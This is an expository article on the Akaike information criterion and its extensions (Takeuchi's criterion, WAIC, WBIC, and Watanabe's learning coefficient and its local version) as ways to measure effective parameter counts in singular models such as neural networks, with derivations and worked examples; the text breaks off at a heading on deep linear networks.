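# The Akaike information criterion and effective parameter counts in neural networks

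## Akaike's criterion and the regular models it assumes

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is a formula that compares statistical models fitted to the same data. It estimates how well each model will predict new data, without requiring any, by adding to the model's error a penalty for every parameter. The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced it in a 1973 conference paper and gave it its usual form in 1974, in *A New Look at the Statistical Model Identification*. In this form, AIC is minus twice the logarithm of the maximized likelihood plus twice the number of independently adjusted parameters, and lower values are better. It was the first model selection criterion to gain wide attention, according to Cavanaugh and Neath's *The Akaike information criterion*, and it remains among the most used.

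A neural network can have billions of parameters, and many of them can change without affecting what the network computes, so it is hard to justify a penalty based on the raw parameter count, as in Akaike's criterion. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory that replaces this count with an effective one, which is usually smaller.

### Why the training loss runs low

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of its d parameters. The likelihood of a setting is the probability (or probability density) that it gives to the observed data. For n independent data points, the training loss is the average negative log-likelihood per point, in natural logarithms:

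Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ|w)

The population loss L(w) is the same average over the true distribution q instead of the sample. It measures how well the setting w predicts fresh data, but nobody can compute it directly because q is unknown. Maximum likelihood fitting picks the setting ŵ with the lowest training loss.

Training loss can make a fitted model look better than it is. Suppose ten flips of a fair coin give seven heads. A model whose one parameter is the probability of heads fits these flips best at 0.7. Its training loss is then 0.611, which is 0.082 lower than the loss of 0.693 at the true value of 0.5. On new flips of the same coin, the fitted value has an expected loss of 0.780, which is 0.087 higher than that of the true value. Each additional parameter gives the model another way to fit the noise, so anyone who compares models by training loss alone will end up choosing the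 largest.

Akaike wanted the model whose fitted version has the highest expected log-likelihood on new data, or equivalently the lowest expected population loss. He arrived at this goal through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's distribution p(x|w) is from the true distribution q(x). The divergence is the average of log(q(x)/p(x|w)) over data from q, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It equals the population loss minus a constant that depends only on q, so both rank models in the same order.

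### Deriving the penalty

The Fisher information matrix F describes how sharply a model's distribution changes as each parameter moves. Its entry for parameters j and k is the average, over data drawn from the model, of the product of the derivatives of log p with respect to wⱼ and wₖ. A small parameter change δ produces a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about ½ δᵀFδ. For the fair coin, F is the single number 4, and a shift of 0.2 gives ½ × 4 × 0.04 = 0.08, close to both of the discrepancies above.

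Now let w₀ be the setting with the lowest population loss. The gap between what the fitted model will do and what it appears to do splits into three parts:

L(ŵ) − Lₙ(ŵ) = [L(ŵ) − L(w₀)] + [L(w₀) − Lₙ(w₀)] + [Lₙ(w₀) − Lₙ(ŵ)]

The first assumption is that the optimum w₀ is unique and lies in the interior of the parameter space. Then ŵ approaches w₀ as the sample grows. The middle bracket averages to zero over repeated samples because w₀ does not depend on the sample.

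The second assumption is that near w₀ the loss is well approximated by a quadratic with an invertible matrix. Both outer brackets compare a minimum with a nearby point. The slope at a minimum is zero, so only the curvature is left:

L(ŵ) − L(w₀) ≈ Lₙ(w₀) − Lₙ(ŵ) ≈ ½ (ŵ − w₀)ᵀ H (ŵ − w₀)

H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the population loss at w₀. This explains why the two discrepancies in the coin example were nearly equal.

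The third assumption is that the estimator is normally distributed around w₀. The quadratic approximation gives ŵ − w₀ ≈ −H⁻¹∇Lₙ(w₀), and the gradient ∇Lₙ(w₀) is an average of n independent terms with mean zero. By the central limit theorem it is approximately normal with covariance G/n, where G is the covariance matrix of the gradient of log p for a single data point. The estimator therefore has covariance H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n, and each of the two outer brackets has the expected value

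tr(GH⁻¹) / 2n

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The last assumption is that the truth is realizable, meaning that some setting of the parameters reproduces q exactly. In that case G and H are both equal to the Fisher information matrix, their product GH⁻¹ is the identity, and the trace is d. So fitting lowers the training loss by about d/2n and raises the population loss by about d/2n, both relative to w₀. The expected gap is d/n. AIC works on a scale 2n times larger, where the gap becomes 2d:

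AIC = 2n Lₙ(ŵ) + 2d

For ten coin flips d/2n is 0.05, so the sample with seven heads was a little worse than average.

Akaike's own argument was less rigorous than this. The 1973 paper mixes exact and approximate identities and gives expansions without stating precise conditions, as de Leeuw (2011) points out in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, a commentary on Akaike's paper of the same name. Akaike and his students later published rigorous versions.

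The assumptions can fail in very simple models. *A generalized AIC for models with singularities and boundaries* (Mitchell, Allman and Rhodes, 2022) considers a fair coin and a model that requires the probability of heads to be at least ½. In about half of all large samples, tails outnumber heads, so the best permitted fit is exactly ½ and the model behaves as if it had no free parameter; in the rest, it behaves as if it had one. The estimator is not normally distributed, since half of its probability is at exactly ½, and the correct penalty is 1 rather than the 2 that AIC adds.

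All four steps describe what happens as n grows with d fixed. When d is a large fraction of n, say half, Cavanaugh and Neath warn that 2d is often much too small and that AIC may then favour models that are too big. A corrected version, AICc, fixes this problem for linear regression and several other model families, but its correction depends on the form of the model.

### Takeuchi's penalty

Realizability is the least believable of the four assumptions and the easiest to drop. Without it, the derivation stops one step earlier, at the trace. Kei Takeuchi proposed the resulting criterion in 1976. It is minus twice the maximized log-likelihood plus 2 tr(GH⁻¹), with G and H estimated from the data.

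The difference can be large even in a textbook model. Shibata (1989), in *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection*, considers the normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, for which d = 2. The trace is ½ plus half the kurtosis of the true distribution (its fourth central moment divided by the square of its variance). Normal data have a kurtosis of 3, so the trace is 2, equal to d. Data from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, have a kurtosis of 6, so the trace is 3.5. For uniform data it is 1.4. The model has two parameters and a nonsingular Fisher information matrix in all three cases, so even for regular models the trace equals the parameter count only in special cases.

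In practice, the gain from Takeuchi's version is uncertain. Cavanaugh and Neath note that the estimated trace can be highly variable, and that when a model misses important structure, its poor likelihood usually outweighs any error in the penalty. A penalty of 2d is therefore often accurate enough for comparing a bad model with an adequate one.

### What AIC selects

Suppose that a model with 3 parameters reaches a log-likelihood of −120.0 and a model with 5 parameters reaches −118.5. Their AIC values are 240 + 6 = 246 and 237 + 10 = 247, so AIC selects the smaller model. Two extra parameters have to raise the log-likelihood by more than 2 to lower the AIC, and here they raised it by 1.5. With 100 data points, the predicted losses per data point are 1.230 and 1.235. The AIC values differ by only 1, and by a common rule of thumb, a model within two units of the lowest AIC still has substantial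 support, while one more than ten units away has essentially none.

Akaike's 1973 paper included two numerical examples of choosing the order k of an autoregressive model, which predicts each value of a time series from the k values before it. On data from Jenkins and Watts, AIC gave an order of 2, the same as the original analysis. On a series that Peter Whittle had analysed, it gave 65, where Whittle had chosen 4 by a succession of likelihood-ratio tests. Akaike took this as a dramatic illustration of how misleading such tests can be. That conclusion seems too strong, since nobody knew the true order, and AIC is known to favour models that are too large when there are many parameters relative to the amount of data.

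Cross-validation gave AIC better support because it measures prediction on held-out points directly and needs no formula for the penalty. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one data point, fits the model to the rest, records the log-probability that the fit gives to the missing point, and repeats this for all n points. Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, showed heuristically that for large n the total equals the maximized log-likelihood minus a trace correction. If the model contains the true distribution, the correction is exactly d, so cross-validation and AIC choose the same model. Otherwise, the correction matches Takeuchi's, as Shibata later showed under stated conditions. But Stone's argument also relies on a unique optimum and an invertible Hessian, so it doesn't support AIC when either is missing.

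A long-standing objection to AIC is that it may not select the true number of parameters, however much data there is. Suppose two nested models both contain the truth, and the larger has one parameter too many. Twice the difference in their log-likelihoods follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which does not change as n grows. This value exceeds 2, AIC's penalty for the extra parameter, in about 16% of large samples, and in those samples AIC picks the larger model. Avoiding this error requires a penalty per parameter that grows with n. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, replaces the 2 with log n and selects the true number of parameters as n grows.

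The usual reply is that AIC has a different target. Shibata questions whether correctness of the selected model should come first, since a model only approximates reality. He also proves that if the true process is an autoregression of infinite order, so that every candidate is wrong, then under some technical conditions choosing the order by AIC attains the lowest achievable one-step prediction error in large samples. No other fixed penalty per parameter always does so. This is slightly odd, because the derivation of 2d assumed that the truth lies inside the model. The result holds because the selected order keeps growing with the sample, and the approximation error becomes small at high orders. The reply is a good one for someone who wants predictions, but the objection stands if the selected dimension is meant to describe the process that generated the data.

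### Regular and singular models

Takeuchi's criterion does not require a realizable truth, but it keeps the other assumptions, most of which amount to requiring that the model be regular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), following Watanabe, states the definition of regularity that researchers now apply to neural networks. A model is regular if different parameter settings always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is everywhere positive definite, so that a small step in any direction changes the distribution at a rate above zero. Otherwise, it is singular. The constrained coin meets both conditions, so regularity alone does not guarantee a penalty of 2d. The optimum must also lie away from the edge of the parameter space.

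Statisticians encountered singular models well before deep learning. Shibata gives the example of a first-order autoregression with an added term that carries over part of the previous random shock. When the two coefficients are equal, their effects cancel and the series is pure noise. Any shared value gives this same distribution, so the optimal parameters for pure noise form a line. E. J. Hannan proved that the maximum likelihood estimates then approach +1 or −1 as the sample grows. There is no single w₀ to which they must converge, so the derivation fails at its first step.

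AIC's penalty can be too small or too large. *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (2015) considers a list of unknown means in which at most one is nonzero, and its position is unknown. If that mean is far from zero, its position is clear from the data and a count of one parameter is right. If all the means are zero, the position has no meaning, and fitting the model selects whichever entry noise has pushed furthest from zero. This improves the fit more than a single ordinary parameter could, so AIC's penalty is too small at every sample size. In a second example, the possible means form a cone. At its tip, the effective count is close to 1 although the model has many more dimensions, so AIC's penalty is too large.

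People still apply the raw parameter count to networks. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) benchmarks quantities meant to predict how well trained networks generalize. It computes the AIC penalty as twice the total number of trainable parameters, so two networks with the same architecture receive the same penalty whatever they have learned.

Neural networks fail the first condition because many weight settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the weights without changing any output. Neural networks can also fail the second condition. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) show that the Fisher information matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial weight setting of a feedforward network of rectified linear units, which output their input if it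 is positive and zero otherwise. This is because doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output.

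## The learning coefficient and WAIC in singular models

The smallest network for which Akaike's derivation fails has one input x, one hidden unit and two weights, a and b. It outputs a·tanh(bx), and the model adds standard normal noise. Suppose the true output is zero for every input. Then every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 reproduces this output, so the optimal settings form a cross in the (a, b) plane instead of a single point w₀.

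For small b, tanh(bx) is close to bx, so near the origin the excess loss (the population loss minus its minimum) behaves like a²b², up to a constant factor. Its second derivatives all vanish at the origin, so its quadratic approximation there is zero. A regular model with two parameters would have an excess loss more like a² + b².

### Counting parameters by volume

The two shapes differ in how much of the parameter space is nearly optimal. As ε goes from 0.01 to 0.0001, the area of the unit square where a² + b² ≤ ε falls a hundredfold, from 0.00785 to 0.0000785. The area where a²b² ≤ ε is √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), which falls only about sixfold, from 0.330 to 0.056.

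In a regular model, each of the d parameters has to stay within a distance proportional to √ε of its best value, so the volume shrinks like ε^(d/2). The exponent is half the number of parameters. Watanabe showed that singular models follow a similar law for small ε:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

V(ε) is the volume of parameter settings with excess loss at most ε, weighted by the prior. The prior is the distribution over parameters chosen before seeing the data. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and its multiplicity m is a positive whole number. Regular models have λ = d/2 and m = 1. The small network has λ = ½ and m = 2, so its effective parameter count 2λ is 1, although it has two weights.

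Watanabe's formal definition uses the integral of the excess loss raised to a power z, again weighted by the prior. For a²b² on the unit square, this integral is 1/(2z + 1)². It becomes infinite at z = −½, so λ = ½, and the exponent of 2 gives m = 2. Most losses are not products like this one, but a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees a change of coordinates that turns any analytic loss (one that equals its Taylor series near each point) into a product of powers near each optimum. Finding those coordinates is usually the hardest part of calculating λ and m.

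Counting the directions in which the loss curves upward is simpler, but it fails as a measure of the effective parameter count. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, a tutorial on Watanabe's theory, uses this same loss to show why. The count at the origin would be zero, even though the weights affect the loss. The tutorial also gives a one-parameter model with excess loss w⁴, for which λ is ¼ and the effective count is half a parameter.

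The learning coefficient depends on the true function as well as the architecture. If the true output is a₀·tanh(b₀x) with both weights nonzero, the optimum consists of two isolated points, (a₀, b₀) and (−a₀, −b₀). The loss is quadratic around each, so λ = 1, the value for a regular model with two parameters.

### Free energy and BIC

The volume law determines how a Bayesian compares models. The free energy Fₙ is minus the log of the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gives to the data. Settings with an excess loss far above 1/n make the data too improbable to contribute much to this average. What remains is roughly the likelihood at the optimum times the volume V(1/n), and taking minus the log gives

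Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

In a regular model the penalty is (d/2) log n, which is half the penalty in BIC. For the small network with n = 10,000, the regular penalty would be 9.2, while the singular formula gives 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4. BIC therefore penalizes singular models too heavily, even in large samples. A later criterion, WBIC, estimates the free energy by sampling. But the model with the lowest free energy does not necessarily predict best, so estimating prediction error, as AIC is designed to do, requires a separate theory.

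### Two roles of the parameter count

In AIC, d determines both the expected excess loss of the fitted model, d/2n, and the expected gap between its training loss and its population loss, d/n. In singular models, these two quantities require different numbers in place of d.

Watanabe's results concern Bayesian prediction, which averages p(x|w) over the posterior instead of selecting one setting ŵ. The Bayes training loss is the average negative log-probability that this mixture gives to the sample, and the Bayes generalization loss is the same average over fresh data. Subtracting the corresponding loss at w₀ from each gives the Bayes training and generalization errors. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved that for large n their expected values are

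generalization error: λ/n

training error: (λ − 2ν)/n

The gap is 2ν/n, where ν is a second constant called the singular fluctuation. In a regular, realizable model, λ = ν = d/2, so the parameter count d determines both constants. If the model is regular but the truth is not realizable, λ is still d/2, but 2ν equals Takeuchi's trace instead of d.

### WAIC and the functional variance

To estimate the generalization loss from the training loss, one needs 2ν. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) obtains it from the posterior:

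WAIC = Bayes training loss + V/n

V here is the functional variance, which is the variance of log p(xᵢ|w) across many parameter settings w drawn from the posterior, summed over the n data points. The expected value of V tends to 2ν, so WAIC has the same expected value as the Bayes generalization loss, up to terms smaller than 1/n. The formula doesn't require d, λ or the true distribution.

Leaving out one data point shows why a variance is the right correction. Let μ and σ² be the posterior mean and variance of log p(xᵢ|w). When σ² is small, the full posterior gives xᵢ a log-probability of about μ + σ²/2. Removing xᵢ from the data divides the posterior weight of each parameter setting w by p(xᵢ|w), which lowers the log-probability of xᵢ to about μ − σ²/2. Training on xᵢ therefore raises its log-probability by about σ². The average increase over the sample is about V/n.

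We can check WAIC on the seven heads in ten flips. With a uniform prior on the probability of heads, the posterior predictive probability of heads is 2/3, and the Bayes training loss is 0.613. The functional variance is 0.914, close to the model's parameter count of one. WAIC is 0.705, compared with 0.706 for exact leave-one-out cross-validation and 0.711 for AIC on the same scale.

Watanabe (2010) proved in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* that this agreement is general. The paper's first theorem is that WAIC and the Bayesian leave-one-out loss differ by an amount of order 1/n² on each dataset, not only on average. The second is that the generalization error and the cross-validation error for the same dataset sum to 2λ/n, plus smaller terms.

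The theorems assume a closed and bounded parameter set, independent data and a log-likelihood that is analytic in the parameters. Tanh networks satisfy the last condition, but networks with rectified linear units do not, because these units have a kink. Near the optimum, the mean of the log-likelihood ratio between the best distribution and the model must also be at least a fixed multiple of its mean square. This inequality holds if the truth is realizable or if the optimum is unique with an invertible Hessian. Otherwise it may fail, and the errors can then behave differently. Networks trained on natural data probably meet neither of these two conditions.

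### The 2010 experiment

Watanabe tested the theorems on an 18-parameter tanh network with three inputs, three hidden units, three outputs and no biases. The true function needed only one hidden unit, so the other two were redundant. Watanabe generated 100 datasets of 200 points each and approximated each posterior with 2,000 draws from ten independent random walks. The table gives each loss or criterion minus the training loss of the true function.

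| Quantity | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes generalization error | 0.0264 | 0.0120 |
| Bayes training error | −0.0511 | 0.0165 |
| WAIC | 0.0278 | 0.0134 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0.0298 | 0.0137 |
| DIC, first version | −35.1 | 19.1 |
| DIC, second version | 0.0415 | 0.0235 |

(For the generalization error, the baseline is the population loss of the true function.)

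From the same simulation, Watanabe estimated λ at about 5.6 and ν at about 7.9, where a regular model would have 9 for both. The effective parameter count was therefore about 11 for generalization error and 16 for the gap between training and generalization error. Adding the raw count divided by the sample size, 18/200 = 0.09, to the Bayes training error would have predicted a generalization error of 0.039, almost 50% above the true value, whereas WAIC was off by about 5%.

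The deviance information criterion (DIC) is a Bayesian counterpart of AIC that predates WAIC. The penalty in its first version compares the average log-likelihood over the posterior with the log-likelihood at the average parameter setting. In a network, that average setting can be meaningless because flipping the signs of all weights into and out of a tanh unit doesn't change the output. The posterior therefore has mirror-image regions, and their average lies near zero, where the unit does almost nothing. The log-likelihood there is extremely low, which makes the penalty large and negative. The second version avoids this problem by using the posterior variance of the total log-likelihood, but it still overestimated the error by more than half.

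WAIC was accurate on average, but across the 100 datasets its correlation with the generalization error was −0.87. The second theorem predicts a negative correlation because the sum of the cross-validation error and the generalization error is almost constant. This negative correlation also occurs in regular models. A low WAIC therefore doesn't indicate that a particular dataset has produced an unusually good fit.

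WAIC can still be useful for comparing models. In a smaller demonstration in the 2007 paper, Watanabe compared six models of increasing size. Average WAIC was 6.21 for the smallest and 2.99 for the second, fell to 0.025 for the third, and then rose slowly to 0.031 for the sixth. Generalization error was also lowest for the third. But for the last four models, WAIC's standard deviation across datasets was between 0.007 and 0.010, several times the difference in average WAIC between neighbouring sizes, so a single dataset might not identify the best of them.

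### Maximum likelihood can do worse

The results above are about averaging over the posterior, whereas AIC is for maximum likelihood, and the two behave very differently in singular models. So even though λ is usually below d/2, it doesn't follow that AIC penalizes neural networks too heavily.

In *On the Problem in Model Selection of Neural Network Regression*, Hagiwara (2002) analysed networks fitted by least squares to pure Gaussian noise. These networks had lower expected training error and higher expected generalization error than regular models. By this measure, they overfit more than their parameter count suggests, so a penalty of 2d would be too small.

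Fukumizu, in *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks*, showed how large the effect can become for tanh networks with biases and one input. He studied the log-likelihood of the best fit minus that of the true distribution. In a regular model, this difference stays bounded as n grows, averaging about d/2. If the network has even one redundant hidden unit, the difference eventually exceeds any fixed bound. With two or more redundant units, it reaches at least a constant multiple of log n, with a probability that does not go to zero.

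This happens because redundant units can fit noise in many different places. Two steep tanh units, for example, can form a bump over any short interval of inputs. Each position gives a nearly independent chance to match the noise, and the gain in log-likelihood there is half the square of a roughly standard normal variable. The largest of M such variables is about √(2 log M), so the best gain is about log M. The number of usable positions grows as a power of n, so the best gain is proportional to log n. AIC's penalty for each extra hidden unit with its bias is fixed at 3 units of log-likelihood. In large enough samples, minimizing AIC will therefore almost always select a network with a redundant unit over the correct one.

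Bayesian averaging mostly avoids this because each such bump occupies a tiny part of the parameter space. Maximum likelihood lacks this protection, and Watanabe considers it inappropriate for singular models. AIC's penalty can also be too large. The curves a·tanh(bx) all pass through the origin and look much alike, so for normally distributed inputs the freedom to choose b adds little, and counting two parameters penalizes the model too much. The generalized AIC of Mitchell and colleagues keeps maximum likelihood but corrects the penalty. Its derivation avoids Taylor series because they do not exist at singularities and boundaries.

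### WAIC in practice

Exact leave-one-out cross-validation requires n separate posteriors. A common shortcut reweights draws from a single posterior by 1/p(xᵢ|w), but a few draws that make xᵢ very improbable can dominate the result. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) stabilizes the weights by Pareto smoothing, which replaces the largest weights with values from a fitted distribution. This method, PSIS-LOO, agrees with WAIC for large n but is more robust in finite samples when the prior is weak or some observations are very influential. It is usually the better choice for a model small enough to sample well, while WAIC's main advantage is its simple link to ν.

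Applied statisticians also use V as an effective number of parameters, as in *Evaluating WAIC and PSIS-LOO for Bayesian Diagnostic Classification Model Selection* (2024). In a singular model, V estimates 2ν, which can differ from the 2λ of singular learning theory, as it did in Watanabe's network.

### Exact values and bounds for λ

Mathematicians have worked out λ for only a few kinds of network. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) covers deep linear networks and networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. Three papers from 2026 add further results.

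Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, studies networks whose activations are powers and shows that λ can be regular once one discounts symmetries, such as rescaling one layer and undoing it in the next. Here d is the number of parameters minus the number of dimensions of symmetry. If only symmetries leave the output unchanged to first order at every optimal setting, λ is exactly d/2. If other directions also leave it unchanged to first order at some optimal setting in the interior, λ is lower, except for some degenerate architectures that the theorem does not cover. For example, if the network's output is b·aʳxʳ, λ is ½ for any nonzero true output but 1/(2r) for a true output of zero.

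*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a general upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations. The bound is exactly ½ for a·tanh(bx) with true output zero. For Watanabe's 18-parameter network, the formula counts all six weights of the one necessary unit but at most six of the twelve weights of the redundant units. This gives λ ≤ 6, close to the estimate of 5.6, although Kurumadani assumes bounded inputs and Watanabe's were normally distributed. The bound is not always tight. For a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and a true output of zero, it is 2, while the exact value is 1.5.

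*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first algorithm that computes λ exactly at a given point for any two-parameter model whose excess loss is equivalent to a polynomial. The algorithm usually has to change coordinates first. It then plots the exponents of each term as a point in the plane and finds where the diagonal enters the region on or above and to the right of these points and the lines joining them. If it enters at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. The single term a²b² gives the point (2, 2), so λ = ½. The sum a² + b² gives the points (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the diagonal crosses the line between them at (1, 1), so λ = 1.

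They applied the algorithm to networks that square their hidden units and reuse the same two-parameter weight matrix in every layer. When the true output was zero, λ at the origin was 3/4 for one layer, 1/4 for two, 3/28 for three, 1/20 for four and 3/124 for five. The effective count, 2λ, fell from 1.5 to about 0.05 while the number of parameters stayed at two. The drop probably comes from reusing the weights, which makes the loss flatter around zero with each added layer, so it is weak evidence about ordinary deep networks.

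These exact values can also be used to test the sampling method that researchers use on larger networks. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found that the method underestimated λ in every case where it gave a number, by 9.7% for one layer and by 75% for five. They used the same sampler settings throughout, and the estimates are sensitive to these settings, so better tuning might reduce the error.

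## Estimating the effective dimensionality of a trained network

Nobody can calculate λ for a whole language model. The exact method requires coordinates that mathematicians have found for only a few special models. Sampling the full posterior would avoid the algebra, but a large network's posterior has far too many separate regions for a sampler to visit. Knowing λ might also be of little use, because it depends on the most degenerate optimum in the parameter space, and training may have ended somewhere else.

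*The Local Learning Coefficient*, a 2023 preprint by Edmund Lau and colleagues published at AISTATS in 2025, defines a learning coefficient for a single solution. The definition uses a local minimum w* of the population loss and a ball around it in which no parameter setting has a lower loss. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the volume of settings in the ball whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than ε follows Watanabe's volume law. The exponent of ε in that law is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ(w*), and the effective parameter count is 2λ(w*). When the multiplicity is 1, halving a small tolerance adds about λ(w*) bits to the information needed to locate the solution.

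The LLC can differ between global minima of the same model. If the excess loss is w₁²w₂⁴, every point on either axis is a global minimum. Near (0, 1) the loss grows like w₁², so the LLC is ½. At the origin the LLC is ¼, which is also the learning coefficient of the whole model because it is the smallest LLC among the global minima.

### From the free energy to an average loss

Within the ball, the free energy is approximately nLₙ(w*) + λ(w*) log n. Subtracting the first term and dividing by log n would give the LLC, but the free energy is an integral over every setting in the ball. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) replaces this integral with an average.

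A tempered posterior is formed by raising the likelihood to a power β, called the inverse temperature, before multiplying it by the prior. Each parameter setting w then has a weight proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w)) times its prior density. At β = 0 the data have no influence, and at β = 1 we have the ordinary posterior. The free energy equals the area under the curve of the tempered posterior's average of nLₙ(w) as β goes from 0 to 1. Since this curve falls continuously, its height at one particular β equals that area, as *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) explains. That β depends on the unknown true distribution, but Watanabe proved in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) that it approaches 1/log n.

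The volume law gives a rough idea of why. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, the density of settings with excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), and tempering multiplies it by exp(−nβε). The average excess loss is then λ/(nβ), which adds λ/β to the average of nLₙ. The data hardly matter below β = 1/n, so we take the area under λ/β from 1/n to 1, which is λ log n. The curve λ/β equals λ log n at β = 1/log n.

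WBIC is the average of nLₙ(w) at that temperature. For a regular model that contains the true distribution, it equals half of BIC plus a term that vanishes as n grows. WBIC leaves out the smaller term −(m − 1) log log n, so on average it overestimates the free energy when m is above 1. Imai studied this problem in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019).

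Substituting WBIC for the free energy gives the LLC estimator:

λ̂(w*) = (n / log n) × (average of Lₙ(w) near w* − Lₙ(w*))

With n = 1,000,000, log n is 13.8 and the factor n/log n is about 72,400. If the loss rises by 0.01 on average, the estimate is about 724, which corresponds to twice as many effective parameters, or about 1,450. For a given n and average loss increase, this result is the same however many weights the network has.

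The coin model, whose true λ is ½, is simple enough to check by exact calculation. With a uniform prior, the formula gives 0.38 for seven heads in ten flips and 0.50 for 700 heads in 1,000 flips.

This estimator derives from BIC, not from AIC or WAIC. It estimates λ, the coefficient of log n in the free energy, whereas WAIC's correction for the gap between training and generalization loss estimates 2ν. The only link between them is that λ also determines the expected Bayes generalization error. An LLC estimate of 724 therefore can't simply replace d in AIC's penalty, even for Bayesian predictions.

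### Sampling near the solution

A sampler cannot easily respect the hard edge of a ball. Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a Gaussian factor centred on the solution, so that the sampling distribution becomes

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

A larger γ holds the samples closer to w*. Lau and colleagues conjecture, without a complete proof, that the Gaussian version has the same coefficient as the ball for suitable γ, and they leave the exact conditions to future work.

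They draw the samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at w = w*.
2. Draw a minibatch (a small subset of the data) and record its average loss Lₘ(w).
3. Compute the gradient of this loss and add Δw to the weights, where Δw = −(ε/2)[nβ∇Lₘ(w) + γ(w − w*)] + η. Here ε is the step size, and η is fresh Gaussian noise with variance ε for each weight.
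4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Discard the early losses, from before the loss levelled off, and average the rest. Subtract Lₙ(w*) and multiply by nβ.

The noise pushes the weights away from the solution, while the gradient pulls them back wherever the loss rises. In directions that barely affect the loss, the weights can move far without raising the average loss much. In the largest experiments, ε was 2 × 10⁻⁸ and n was 1,000,000, so each step was an ordinary gradient step with a learning rate of about 0.0007, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.00014 in every weight.

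With minibatches, each sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step, but they add error. Lau and colleagues checked this error on a small ReLU network by running a slower sampler that uses the full dataset and rejects inaccurate steps. The two methods gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points.

For transformers, researchers now often use a variant that adapts the step size to each weight. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses such a variant and treats n, β and γ all as settings to choose.

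### Older effective parameter counts

Long before the LLC, Moody's *The Effective Number of Parameters* extended Akaike's argument to neural networks and other nonlinear models trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. To second order, the expected squared error on test data exceeds the training error by 2σ²p/n, where σ² is the noise variance. The effective number of parameters, p, is a trace that usually differs from the parameter count and shrinks as weight decay increases. Moody tested the formula by fitting a sum of three sigmoid (S-shaped) functions to samples of 50 points. It matched the count implied by the measured errors, while a version that treated the model as linear failed except at very strong weight decay. Since p describes the gap between training and test error, its nearest counterpart in Watanabe's theory is 2ν, not 2λ.

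Around the same time, MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, interpreted a Bayesian method of Gull and Skilling in terms of the number of parameters that the data determine. The usual formula for this number is

N = Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + z)

The hᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which are the curvatures of the loss in perpendicular directions, and z is a positive constant. A direction counts as one parameter if its curvature is far above z, and as almost none if its curvature is far below z.

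Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, applied this formula to image classifiers of increasing width trained on CIFAR-100. As width grew, the test loss fell, rose and fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Once the networks were wide enough to reach a training loss near zero, the effective dimensionality N followed the test loss closely, although the raw parameter count kept rising. They computed N from only the 100 largest eigenvalues, so it could not exceed 100 and its absolute size means little.

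Another of their experiments illustrates what an undetermined direction is. They trained a network with 2,181 parameters to separate two spirals of points. Moving the weights a long way along the 500 flattest directions left every label unchanged. A move about 100 times smaller along the three most curved directions clearly shifted the boundary between the classes.

If the loss is exactly quadratic around w*, the average in the LLC estimator has a closed form, and 2λ̂ equals the Hessian count N with z = γ/(nβ). With γ = 1 and n = 1,000,000, this z is about 0.000014. The two measures differ only because real losses are not quadratic.

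This difference changes the result for w₁²w₂⁴. Its Hessian, like that of a²b², is zero at the origin, so N is 0 for any z, while λ is ¼. If we take this function as the training loss, average it exactly over the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, and set n = 1,000,000, the LLC formula gives 0.242. The Hessian is still informative at such points, since half its rank is a lower bound on λ. Hoogland and van Wingerden, who argue against Hessian measures in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (2023), concede this in a footnote.

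The Hessian count also changes when one rewrites the same network in different coordinates, so Maddox and colleagues compare only models with the same parameterization. The true LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, but its estimate does so only if the sampler also adapts to the new coordinates. Lau and colleagues got stable estimates when they rescaled adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, but they set the step sizes by hand to match each rescaling.

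### Calibration on deep linear networks

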